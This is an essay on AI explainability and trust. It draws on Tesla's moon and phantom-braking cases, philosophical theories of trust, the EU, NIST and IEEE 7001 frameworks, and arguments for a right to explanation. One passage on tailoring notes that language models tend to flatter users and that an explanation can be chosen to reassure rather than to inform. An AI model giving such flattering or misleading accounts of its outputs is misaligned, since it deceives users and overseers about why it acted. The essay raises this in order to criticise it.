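# Whether explanation can make AI trustworthy, and what it does after an unexpected failure

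## What trust, trustworthiness and explanation mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to explain why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Much of the interest in it rests on the claim that an AI system used in medicine, hiring, the courts or driving deserves trust only if someone can explain its outputs to the people they affect. Critics answer that a good enough record of correct results justifies trust without an explanation. The disagreement is sharpest after a system has failed in a way that neither its developers nor its users foresaw, because the failure reveals a gap in the record, and nobody knows at first how large it is.

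In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video in which his car's driving software repeatedly displayed a low, yellowish full moon as a yellow (or orange) traffic light while he drove down a highway. He wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", but how much it slowed is uncertain. *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, in the AI Incident Database, records the slowing as alleged. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* notes that the speed on the car's screen does not appear to change.

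People can ask why this failure happened, how often it will happen, whether Tesla has fixed it, and who is accountable for it. Those who demand "an explanation" often want an answer to one of the last three questions rather than the first.

Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that slows the car for every traffic light it detects, including green lights and lights that are off. The car was therefore doing what Tesla designed it to do when it slowed down after the software classified the moon as a traffic light. It is harder to explain why the software made that classification. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) points out that the moon was unusually yellow and low in the sky. That makes the mistake understandable to a person, but it is still a guess about what happened in the software. The moon's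 color, height or shape, or a missing estimate of its distance, might have made the difference, and we can't tell which from the video.

There is even less evidence about how often the error occurs. A second owner replied with a video of the same error, and others had reported cars treating the sun as a red light, but a few clips can't establish a rate without a count of the miles driven under the moon without the error. Tesla had used a software update to correct an earlier error, in which a car slowed for a Burger King sign, but Business Insider mentions no such update for the moon. The first owner addressed his complaint to Elon Musk, who had not commented on the video when Input published *Tesla's Autopilot thinks the moon is a big old traffic light*. The feature was a beta version that owners had to switch on themselves, which gives the company some room to say that the driver took the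 risk.

A much larger case shows how widely the answers can differ. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into "phantom braking", sudden slowing with nothing in the lane ahead, in about 695,000 Teslas. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), its closing summary from June 2026, records two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022 and a long decline in reports afterwards: 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The problem has probably become rare, though complaints are a rough measure because they also rose and fell with publicity. NHTSA noted that some of the behavior coincided with Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, but it did not say why the cars braked. It closed the case without any action by the manufacturer and added that closing it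 was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

People say they trust their cars and trust their doctors, but most philosophers think these are different attitudes. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Durán and Pozzi (2025) illustrate the difference with a light bulb. Someone who flips a switch relies on the bulb, in that she acts on the expectation that it will work as it usually does. If the room stays dark, she may be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed or want an apology. A patient relies on a physician in the same way for competent diagnosis and the right prescription, but she also expects him to act in her interest. If he fails her, she may justifiably feel betrayed and demand that he explain himself.

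Philosophers who analyze trust as an attitude take it to be reliance plus an "extra factor", but they disagree about what the factor is. Karen Jones takes it to be the expectation that the other person will be favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her, while for Katherine Hawley it is a commitment that the other person has taken on. Either way, a demand for explanation is already part of ordinary trust between people. But a patient who asks her physician to explain a diagnosis is asking him to justify his conduct, not to describe how his brain produced the diagnosis. People arguing about AI sometimes confuse these two kinds of request.

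Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a person, system or organization deserve trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Trust and trustworthiness often fail to match. Zholia Alemi practiced as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. Prejudice produces the opposite error when people refuse to believe a reliable witness because of her race or sex. Both errors also occur with machines. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, imagine a judge who puts great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver who distrusts a navigation system that works well. A survey showing that users trust a product is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they should.

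### Whether trust in a machine makes sense

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) says that a person who trusts someone has confidence in them, believes they are competent, and is vulnerable to what they do. She also expects them to act from goodwill or a commitment to her, and may feel betrayed if they let her down. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the others, because it has no feelings toward anyone and cannot properly be blamed.

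A less demanding theory, the rational account, treats trust as just a calculation that the other party will perform as expected, and AI easily meets this standard. Ryan replies that this is reliance, not trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him as long as the sanctions last, but they would be unwise to trust him, and the rational account cannot explain why because it ignores motives. Ryan concludes that "reliable AI" should replace "trustworthy AI". He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy moves responsibility away from its makers. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should not be able to claim in its defence that the car was acting autonomously.

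In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend calling AI systems trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an AI system has something close enough to obligations because it has a function. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should work, and the same is true of a navigation device or a program that reads scans. On their account, a system is more trustworthy at a task the more disposed it is, under normal conditions, to perform its function in the way its designers intended.

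Kelp and Simion address betrayal with an example from Hawley. A colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day. The others may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but they have no claim on the sandwiches, so if he comes without them they can be disappointed but not betrayed. Betrayal requires an expectation of what someone *should* do. If nothing more is required, then a machine that ought to work and does not can betray its users. But this seems to show only that the machine failed to do what it should, not that it is to blame. A heart that stops also fails to do what it should, and nobody holds it responsible. Ryan's objection was about responsibility, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions.

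The function-based view also has trouble with systems whose function is itself questionable. J. Adam Carter gives the example of YouTube's recommender, which could be excellent at its function of keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Rune Nyrup has raised a similar worry. Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and that this is the right result. They may be right, but that doesn't help a viewer who wants to know whether to believe the videos. It is also unclear whether a low yellow moon is part of the "normal conditions" for a traffic-light detector. The moon is in the sky most nights, but Tesla's engineers may not have had it in mind.

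Both sides of this dispute want systems that work, but on explanation they differ mainly over who owes it. Ryan allows trust in companies and the people who work for them, so on his view people owe other people an explanation after a failure, and the machine is only the subject of that explanation. On the function-based view, an explanation can also be evidence of whether the machine is disposed to work as it should.

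### Building for trustworthiness

An engineer who aims at trust and an engineer who aims at trustworthiness will build different things. Marketing can raise trust, and so can a friendly interface; neither makes the brakes better. Kästner and colleagues offer a definition for engineers. A system is trustworthy to a given person in a given context if and only if

(a) it works properly in that context, and

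(b) that person, if she came to believe that it works properly, would have good justification for believing so.

They leave "works properly" vague on purpose. They say a hiring system must be fair to work properly, even if no one wrote fairness into its specification. Condition (b) implies, perhaps strangely, that the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. In their example, a new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to her oncologist friend, who has no insight into it.

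Trustworthiness should come before trust because designers have considerable control over whether a system works and what evidence they supply with it, but very little over a user's temperament, past experience or friends. An untrustworthy system also does damage in court whether or not the judge likes it. Finally, trust in a system that works badly is likely to collapse at the first serious failure, whereas a system that works well can earn trust through use.

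Explanation is relevant to condition (b), because an accurate account of how a system works can justify the belief that it works properly. Kästner and colleagues think it often will. The definition also allows other justifications, which might include test results or a long record of use, and a view called computational reliabilism holds that this sort of evidence is enough. An explanation cannot make a system meet condition (a). If the system works badly, a good explanation will only help people see that it does.

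### Opacity and explanation

Much modern AI needs special explanations because it is opaque. Opacity is easily confused with secrecy, which a company can end by publishing its code. Publication would not solve the problem that Buijsman (2026) describes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. In a deep neural network, the type of program behind most image recognition, engineers can inspect every operation that leads from input to output. But there are too many operations for anyone to survey, and they are "sub-symbolic", meaning that a single multiplication deep in the network does not stand for anything a person could name, such as "round" or "yellow" in Buijsman's example of the moon. Durán and Pozzi make the same point, that nobody could stop such a network at a given moment and account for its whole state, let alone for the step before and the step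 after.

In Buijsman's terms, the missing explanation is why the system produced one output rather than another. The car slowed rather than holding its speed because it detects traffic lights and slows for them, but there is no public explanation of why it detected a traffic light rather than nothing at all. One can ask such questions about a single output or about a system's general behavior. The lack of general explanations makes errors so hard to anticipate that developers mostly find them through extensive testing, or customers encounter them while driving.

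Some tools do answer questions of this form. Durán and Pozzi describe Qualitative Input Influence, which measures how strongly each input affects an output. Its inventors applied it to a program that had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 received that classification. The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his country of origin, as one might suspect. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the classification was right. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the general point with melanoma. One can show that a program classified a mole as cancerous because it was large and asymmetrical without showing that the mole is cancerous.

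### What the official lists leave open

Governments have tried to define trustworthy AI by listing what it requires. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group appointed by the Commission asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. The group also set seven requirements, which Altiorem's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, lists as human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

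The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. They appear in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk-management framework that the agency is now revising. By NIST's account, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure, and resilient when something goes wrong; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias kept in check. NIST also separates three terms that others lump together. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user. Explanation in Buijsman's sense covers parts of both explainability and interpretability.

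Researchers make similar distinctions. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, treats transparency and justified reliance on a robust system as separate themes in the papers' definitions.

Listing explanation, robustness (how well performance holds up in unfamiliar conditions) and accountability (having to answer to people who can impose consequences) separately does not show that a system could have any of them without the others. A car inspection form has separate lines for brakes and tires, but a car with bald tires will not stop properly even if its brakes work. NIST says that the characteristics it lists influence each other and that accountability presupposes transparency. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness but makes no such claim for explainability, which it presents as a help in debugging,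 monitoring and audit. Both camps could quote its position on transparency, which is that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is.

Three claims about explanation therefore need separate tests.

1. Explanation is necessary: no AI system deserves trust unless someone can explain its outputs. A single opaque system that deserved trust on its record alone would refute this.
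2. Explanation is sufficient: a system whose outputs someone can explain deserves trust for that reason. A system with accurate explanations and bad results would refute it.
3. Explanation becomes necessary once a system has failed unexpectedly. Someone can hold this and reject the claim that explanation is always necessary, on the ground that a good record was enough until the failure revealed something the record had missed. To refute it, one would have to show that testing, repair or a change in how people use the system can restore the grounds for trust while the cause of the failure remains unexplained.

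## Explanations fitted to the person who asks

An output can have more than one explanation, though people who argue over these claims often talk about "the explanation". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. The first finding Miller presents is that people explain by contrast. Someone who asks why an event happened nearly always wants to know why it happened instead of something else she expected. Miller calls the event the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil", terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

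People usually don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, although the right answer depends on it. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but not if he wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would be an equally good reason to turn it on.

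The same thing happens with software. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by counting legs, eyes and wings. Suppose it labels a picture a beetle. If the user wonders why it didn't choose "spider", the answer is that the animal has six legs rather than eight. Flies also have six legs, so if she wonders why it didn't choose "fly", the answer is that the animal has two eyes rather than five. Neither answer lists everything that makes something a beetle. A contrastive answer is often easier to give than a complete one because the explainer only needs to find a difference between two cases, and can be ignorant of many of the other causes. That is encouraging for opaque systems, provided the system really used that difference.

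Even when the person asking has a foil in mind, an event usually has more causes than they want to hear. People pick one or two and call them the explanation, and Miller warns that cognitive biases affect the choice. He also argues that showing someone the whole chain of causes is not explaining, because most laypeople could do nothing with it. Statistics alone don't satisfy people either. A passenger who learns how often cars like hers brake unnecessarily still doesn't know why hers did, though the rate may matter more to her when she decides whether to ride again. Explaining is also a kind of conversation, so the explainer has to guess what the listener already knows.

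### The same braking, explained to five people

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a passenger along a clear road one afternoon when it brakes hard near a footbridge, and a van hits it from behind. The company's records show that the software mistook the bridge's shadow for a stopped car, that the previous version would not have done so, and that other cars passed the bridge that morning without slowing. This invented case is more clear-cut than most real ones.

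| Who asks | Question | Useful answer | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why did it brake when the road was clear? | It mistook a shadow for a stopped car. Nothing was in the way. | A ranking of the pixels that most influenced the software |
| Fleet operator | Why did this car brake when others passed the bridge this morning? | The shadow crosses the road only in the afternoon, so cars should avoid the road at that time until engineers fix the fault. | "It mistook a shadow for a car", with nothing about where else that could happen |
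| Engineer | Why did the software detect a car rather than a shadow, and why only since the update? | The features of the image that tipped the classification, and what the update changed | The passenger's answer, which she already knows |
| Accident investigator | Why did the braking end in a collision rather than a jolt? | A timed log of what the sensors recorded, when and how hard the car braked, and how close the van was | A general description of how the car detects obstacles |
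| Regulator | Why did the company's tests miss this, and how many other cars could do it? | What the tests covered, how often cars braked for nothing before and after the update, and how many cars have it | A detailed account of this one image |

The five questions also call for different evidence. The passenger compares what the car did with what she expected, and the record of one trip is enough to answer her. The operator compares one car with others, so he needs their records too. The engineer compares the current software with the version from a month ago, and she can do little unless someone has kept that version.

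Passengers seem to want explanations in unusual situations. Most participants interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) stressed the need for them, and one said, "If it suddenly brakes hard, I really hope it gives an explanation." Drivers may be in a different position because they have to watch the road. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) doubt that real-time explanations would be useful to drivers at all.

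### Two schemes for sorting audiences

McDermid and colleagues, who work on the safety of critical systems, sort explanations by who needs them, for what purpose and when. They list six purposes: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenging a decision, and continual improvement. Before anyone uses a system, a regulator deciding whether to approve it needs "global" explanations, which describe the model as a whole. After an accident, an investigator needs both global explanations and "local" ones, which concern a single output. A mortgage applicant needs a local explanation at the time of the decision so that she can challenge it. A doctor needs one before acting on the system's advice.

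McDermid and colleagues illustrate what a regulator might gain from explanations with two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. Both were right about 87% of the time, so test results gave little reason to prefer either. DeepLIFT, a tool that scores how much each input contributes to an output, attributed noticeable importance to age and gender in one network and almost none in the other. They warn that this doesn't show which network is less biased, since removing a characteristic from a model's inputs rarely removes the bias. But the regulator could ask about a difference that the accuracy figures did not reveal.

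IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to let assessors test transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has a separate scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published version keeps five levels for each group.

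For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. At level 3 the robot must have a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 one that answers "what would you do if…?" The draft leaves level 5 for users undefined. The scale for investigators starts with a device that records the robot's surroundings before an accident, then adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements, then the robot's high-level decisions, then the reasons for those decisions, and finally tools for viewing all of these records.

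A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. In principle, a robot could therefore comply by coming with a suitable manual, even if it provided nothing for investigators. Winfield and colleagues say that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and they want manufacturers to report a level for every group.

Unlike McDermid and colleagues' table, IEEE 7001 gives an assessor something definite to check. It also covers the van driver in the example above, who never chose to deal with a robotaxi. But it has no obvious place for someone like the mortgage applicant, who is subject to a system's decision without operating it. Neither scheme has an entry for the engineer. McDermid and colleagues leave out developers because so much research already serves them, and IEEE treats designers as the people who must provide transparency to everyone else.

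### What people ask for

Both schemes are based on experts' judgment about what each group needs. Two interview studies provide more direct evidence, and their results suggest that a job title is a poor guide to those needs.

For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, for an average of 23 minutes each. They turned the results into a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists what people in each role want explained. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they got. This is a little surprising, because the consent form described AI systems as "black boxes" and mentioned trust, which would probably encourage people to ask for explanations.

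Many of them wanted to know how a system fails and misleads. They asked about edge cases, where a system reaches its limits, and about its training data. Several preferred to "poke around" by changing the inputs to see what happened, or to talk to the engineers who had built the system. People in different roles sometimes needed the same explanation. But the study had only 18 participants, whom the researchers recruited through their own professional contacts. All had postgraduate degrees and many had worked with military systems, so the study is weak evidence of what someone refused a mortgage would want.

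The other study, from Patel's (2026) University of Ottawa doctoral thesis, *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, concerns a real series of failures. In 16 crashes, Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit stationary emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. Patel described the crashes to 26 people, including engineers, AI developers, drivers, police officers, lawyers and judges, and asked each what they would want to know.

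Twenty-four of the 26 people asked about perception, mainly why the car had not detected the vehicle ahead. Twenty-three asked about more than one thing, such as why the car didn't brake or why Autopilot disengaged so late. Patel found no link between a person's category and the actions they asked about. Only the phrasing differed by category: engineers and developers tended to ask neutrally about root causes, while police officers, lawyers and judges tended to ask who was to blame. Three people showed little or no interest in an explanation.

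With three to five people in most categories, Patel could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. The study also included no crash investigators or transport policy makers, whose needs are probably the most specialized. Still, the interviews show how a person's experience can shape the foil. One police officer wondered whether the software could recognize emergency vehicles parked at a 45-degree angle across more than one lane, as crews park them at a crash. An engineer asked how many obstacles the system had avoided before the one it ignored. Nobody would have predicted either question from a table of stakeholders, so an explainer would do better to ask people what they had expected to happen.

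In practice, companies seem to have done little of this. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, by Jessica Newman, discusses a 2020 study of 20 organizations that used explanation tools, based on interviews with roughly 30 people. Most uses were internal. Engineers used the tools as "sanity checks" and to find spurious correlations, where a model has learned to depend on something irrelevant. Interviewees said privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good explanations in real time kept them from offering more to users, and many organizations were unclear about what explanations were for. In another 2020 study, 20 designers at IBM said the available techniques largely fell short of what users expected.

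Newman concludes that engineers' needs come first, and suggests that engineers may have too little incentive to tell outsiders where their models go wrong. Both studies predate chatbots that explain themselves in fluent prose, so users may get more explanations now. Putting engineers first isn't necessarily bad for users. A passenger benefits if an engineer finds and fixes the shadow problem, but she can't know whether that happened unless someone tells her.

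### Tailoring and reassurance

Anyone who chooses an explanation to suit the listener can also choose one the listener would like to hear. Miller himself notes that if the aim is trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might work better than the true cause. The robotaxi interviewees wanted explanations to give emotional support as well as information, and a company could give that support honestly or dishonestly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs, points out that the models tend to agree with people and flatter them. People may then accept an explanation because it fits what they already believed.

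To distinguish tailoring from reassurance, it helps to check whether the accounts given to different audiences are consistent with one another and with the facts. In the robotaxi case, one would compare the five answers and check each against the company's records. "It mistook a shadow for a stopped car" passes because, although it leaves out the update, it doesn't contradict anything the engineer knows. "The car braked to avoid a hazard" fails because there was no hazard.

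Some designers are trying to build this test into their systems. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends linking the technical, managerial and public accounts of a system to the same body of evidence and keeping assumptions and disagreements visible. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) presents XstrAI, a set of language-model agents that plan and write a separate account for each audience. Another agent checks each account against the evidence and can send it back for revision.

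Accounts that pass the test can still mislead. If the company tells the passenger about the shadow but not that every car with the new software has the same fault, each statement is true. Yet she may get into another car that she would otherwise have refused. IEEE 7001 deals with this better than a bare consistency rule, because it requires information to be "honest", which Winfield and colleagues take to rule out deceptive as well as false information. Accounts can also be consistent without being faithful to the model, because if a tool misreports what the model did, five accounts that match the tool's report will all be wrong.

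### When an honest explanation fails

Explanation can fail even if nobody hides anything. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model in which explaining is a search for common ground.

In Truong and colleagues' model, the explainer's knowledge is a network of $N_R$ concepts, including a target that the listener doesn't understand. The listener shares $N_K$ of the others, but neither party knows which ones, or how many. At each step the explainer proposes a concept. If the listener shares it, the explainer can build a path from it to the target and the explanation succeeds. Otherwise the explainer tries another. To make explanation as easy as possible, Truong and colleagues assume that both parties are honest and rational and want the explanation to succeed, that they communicate perfectly, that every concept connects to every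 other, and that the listener accepts any path, however long.

The search is then like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, and the expected number of attempts is

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

Under the formula, an explainer with 300 concepts needs 100 attempts if the listener shares two of them, 30 if she shares nine, and 10 if she shares 29. The first few shared concepts save the most time, and each further one saves less. The formula therefore has no threshold of shared knowledge beyond which explanation becomes much easier, although Truong and colleagues describe one.

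Attempts also take time and effort, so the parties have to decide when to stop. If success is worth $B$, the expected benefit of attempt number $t$ is

$$E(B_t) = B\,\frac{\mu_t}{N_R - t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is their current estimate of how many concepts they share. They should stop once this falls to the cost of the attempt or below. A failed attempt has two opposite effects. It eliminates one useless concept, which improves the odds for the next attempt, but it also suggests that they share less than they thought, which lowers $\mu_t$.

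Suppose they initially consider every possible number of shared concepts equally likely. The chance of success is then 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. If success is worth five times the effort of an attempt, they should give up after three failures. With 300 concepts, they would still expect to share about 59 of the 296 that remain. Stopping is rational even though an explanation almost certainly exists.

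People who are confident about how many concepts they share keep trying longer, because a few failures barely change their estimate. Truong and colleagues simulated a case with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10. When the variance of the initial estimate was half its mean, the expected benefit rose and then declined. When the variance equaled or exceeded the mean, the benefit fell from the start. Expertise is a disadvantage here because, with the same overlap, an explainer who knows more has more unhelpful places to begin.

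Truong and colleagues conclude that trust may be permanently necessary for using complex AI, because users will often have to choose between rejecting a useful output and accepting it unexplained. This seems too strong, because the explainer in their model guesses blindly, while tailoring an explanation means using what one knows about the listener to guess well. In their own example, an engineer wants to explain a random forest to a doctor. A random forest is a program that combines the results of many simple decision trees. The engineer might never think of comparing it to getting several second opinions, but an engineer who knows how doctors work could start with that comparison and succeed at once.

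The model has more worrying implications for systems whose concepts have few human counterparts, because knowing the listener won't help if the system and the listener share almost no concepts. Truong and colleagues don't think trust is a good substitute in such cases, because a person who merely accepts an answer can't adapt it or pass it on properly. They recommend that developers build independently verified records of correct results in particular fields, like the record that leads people to rely on a calculator.

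## The argument that trust requires an explanation after a failure

If explanation can fail even between honest people, users will often have to accept systems they don't understand. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) accept that this is true when a customer signs up. A bank that uses machine learning can't tell her in advance exactly how its software will treat her, so she can't learn this from the terms, however carefully she reads them. Kim and Routledge argue that she can still give good consent if the bank is ready to explain itself later.

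1. When a company uses people's data in ways that nobody can predict, their informed consent is incomplete without an assurance that they can trust the company.
2. A company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards is unique in helping to give that assurance.
3. So a right to "ex post" explanation, which comes after a decision or failure, uniquely helps to complete informed consent.

The right in question is a moral one. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's data protection law already grants a legal version.

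### Consent to something nobody can predict

On the usual account of consent, a person permits a company to do something based on an explanation of it. Her consent is meaningful if she is competent, chooses freely, and learns enough from the explanation about what she is permitting. Philosophers usually defend these conditions by appeal to autonomy, because someone who meets them governs her own life.

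In machine learning, ψ is the weak point. Companies use machine learning so that software can find patterns its developers never specified, so they can't say beforehand which data will matter or what the software will infer. The software can also make objectionable errors even when no one has been negligent. Kim and Routledge draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed that doctors can never completely describe the risks of a treatment either.

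Kim and Routledge conclude that consent has a second purpose. A company that asks for consent invites the customer to trust it with whatever neither of them can foresee, much as someone who makes a promise invites another person to count on it. A customer can reasonably trust a company that is ready to answer for what it does, and she needs some evidence of that readiness before she agrees. Kim and Routledge don't base this trust on goodwill, because few people expect a credit card company to care about them.

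Kim and Routledge accept the objection that people can consent to unknown risks, but reply that such consent is of poor quality, and that the quality of consent has mattered in medical research since the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Their reply is convincing for a loan or a medical trial, but high-quality consent seems a high standard for a website that recommends films.

The larger difficulty is that many people an AI system can hurt never consented to anything. The van driver who ran into the braking robotaxi in the earlier example had not accepted any terms of service. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. They suggest that a government agency could receive explanations on the public's behalf, but this would mainly reassure users and inform policy. If the van driver has a claim to an explanation, it must come from the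 harm the company did him rather than from consent.

### The Apple Card and two rights to explanation

Kim and Routledge's main example is the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple developed with Goldman Sachs and launched in August 2019. David and Jamie Hansson, a married couple, both applied. David's credit limit was twenty times Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. When they complained, a customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs later said that it did not make decisions based on factors like gender. That did not rule out discrimination, because a model can discriminate by gender even if gender is not among its inputs.

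To show what a better answer would contain, Kim and Routledge use a simple linear model:

$$y_i = \sum_k \beta_k\, x_{i,k}$$

Here $y_i$ might be the credit limit of applicant $i$, $x_{i,k}$ is one of her characteristics, and $\beta_k$ is the weight the model gives it. A "generic" explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights, while a "specific" explanation lists those with the largest products $\beta_k x_{i,k}$, which had the most effect on this applicant's limit.

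A generic explanation of a model and an explanation of one applicant's result can emphasize different factors. Suppose each unit of income adds $4,000 to the credit limit and each unit of credit history adds $2,000, with both measured from the average applicant. If a woman has an average income and a credit history three units below average, her history lowers her limit by $6,000 and her income has no effect. A generic explanation would still list income first, and she might waste a year trying to earn more. Goldman Sachs told the Hanssons less than either kind of explanation would, since it named only a factor that the model supposedly ignored. Many models are not linear, and Kim and Routledge admit that companies may find those much harder to explain.

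Kim and Routledge defend two rights to ex post explanation, and each covers both generic and specific explanations. People whom a company's system has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial* explanation of what happened and why, in terms they can understand. Everyone whose data the company uses has a right to an *updating* explanation of how it has used them. They imagine a student who has relied on a job search engine for a year, reads that algorithms can discriminate, and wonders whether to keep using it. They compare her to a patient who agreed to have tissue removed and whose doctors later want it for research. The doctors should tell him about the new use and let him refuse.

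The remedial right would be close to useless without the updating right. Kim and Routledge write as though the company had discriminated against Jamie Hansson, but the gap between two credit limits doesn't prove that, and she could hardly have proved it without the explanation she was asking for. If only victims could demand explanations, a company could refuse her one until she showed that she was a victim. Kim and Routledge avoid this by giving the updating right to people who only suspect that something went wrong.

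### Why compensation is not enough

A company might prefer to pay for any harm without explaining it. Kim and Routledge's first objection is that the victim then can't tell who should put things right or what they need to correct. The trouble with the Apple Card might have been in the bank's model, or in data someone else supplied. The law could solve part of this problem by making the card's issuer pay regardless of fault. But the customer still wouldn't know whether her limit was a mistake, and paying her wouldn't correct the model for the next applicant.

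They also argue that money alone doesn't right a wrong. The company owes its victim an apology or an expression of regret, and a genuine apology includes an explanation. They don't accept "the algorithm did it" as that explanation, which should be what a wrongdoer ought to tell a victim rather than what would interest a computer scientist.

This seems right, but the explanation is now about what the company did rather than how its model works. Goldman Sachs could have written to Jamie Hansson: "We don't know why our model gave you such a low limit. We released it without checking whether it treated women and men alike, and we should have checked." If true, that would have been a decent apology, even though it explained nothing about the model. An apology has to account for the company's conduct, but not for how the software reached its output, unless the company should have known that too.

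### Whether something else would give the same assurance

According to the second premise, readiness to explain is "unique". Later in their article, Kim and Routledge call it only a fitting sign of commitment and add that it is "perhaps not exhaustive". This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it supports only a right to assurance if a company could reassure its customers in some other way. The company may then choose what form the assurance takes, such as a warranty, an independent audit or an easy way to leave.

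Warranties work well for toasters because it is obvious when a toaster has stopped working, but people can't tell that a credit limit is too low just by looking at it.

Audits do better because an auditor with thousands of applications could compare the limits of similar men and women and find a bias that no single applicant would notice. The Hanssons noticed a gap only because two people in one household applied. Strandburg (2019) reports in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that some legal scholars have criticized the focus on explaining decisions to the individuals concerned and put more weight on accountability to the public. They are probably right when the aim is to detect discrimination, but an audit doesn't tell a particular applicant whether the model got her case wrong.

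A right to leave is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. Kim and Routledge say that trust is a "Bayesian" attitude, which should rise and fall with the evidence, so customers need updates. But it doesn't follow that the evidence has to be an explanation. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 90% chance that a robotaxi is sound and brakes for no reason on one trip in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw and does so on one trip in 100. After a single false braking, Bayes' rule gives

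$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.92$$

One failure has raised the probability of a flaw from 10% to 92%. A convincing explanation could lower it at once, but 500 further trips without a false braking would also lower it, to about 7%.

However, those trips are strong evidence only if they resemble the one that went wrong. If the car brakes for the afternoon shadow of a footbridge, 500 morning trips prove very little, and without an explanation nobody knows to test in the afternoon. So other evidence can take the place of an explanation, but an explanation helps people tell which evidence is relevant, which is a good reason to want one after a failure.

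### Self-advocacy and predictability

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues for a similar right without relying on consent or trust. She bases it on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules they live under, planning their lives around those rules, and contesting mistakes. This interest is strongest where they can't avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a court, a welfare office or the job market. Her example of someone denied informed self-advocacy is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without ever being told the charge.

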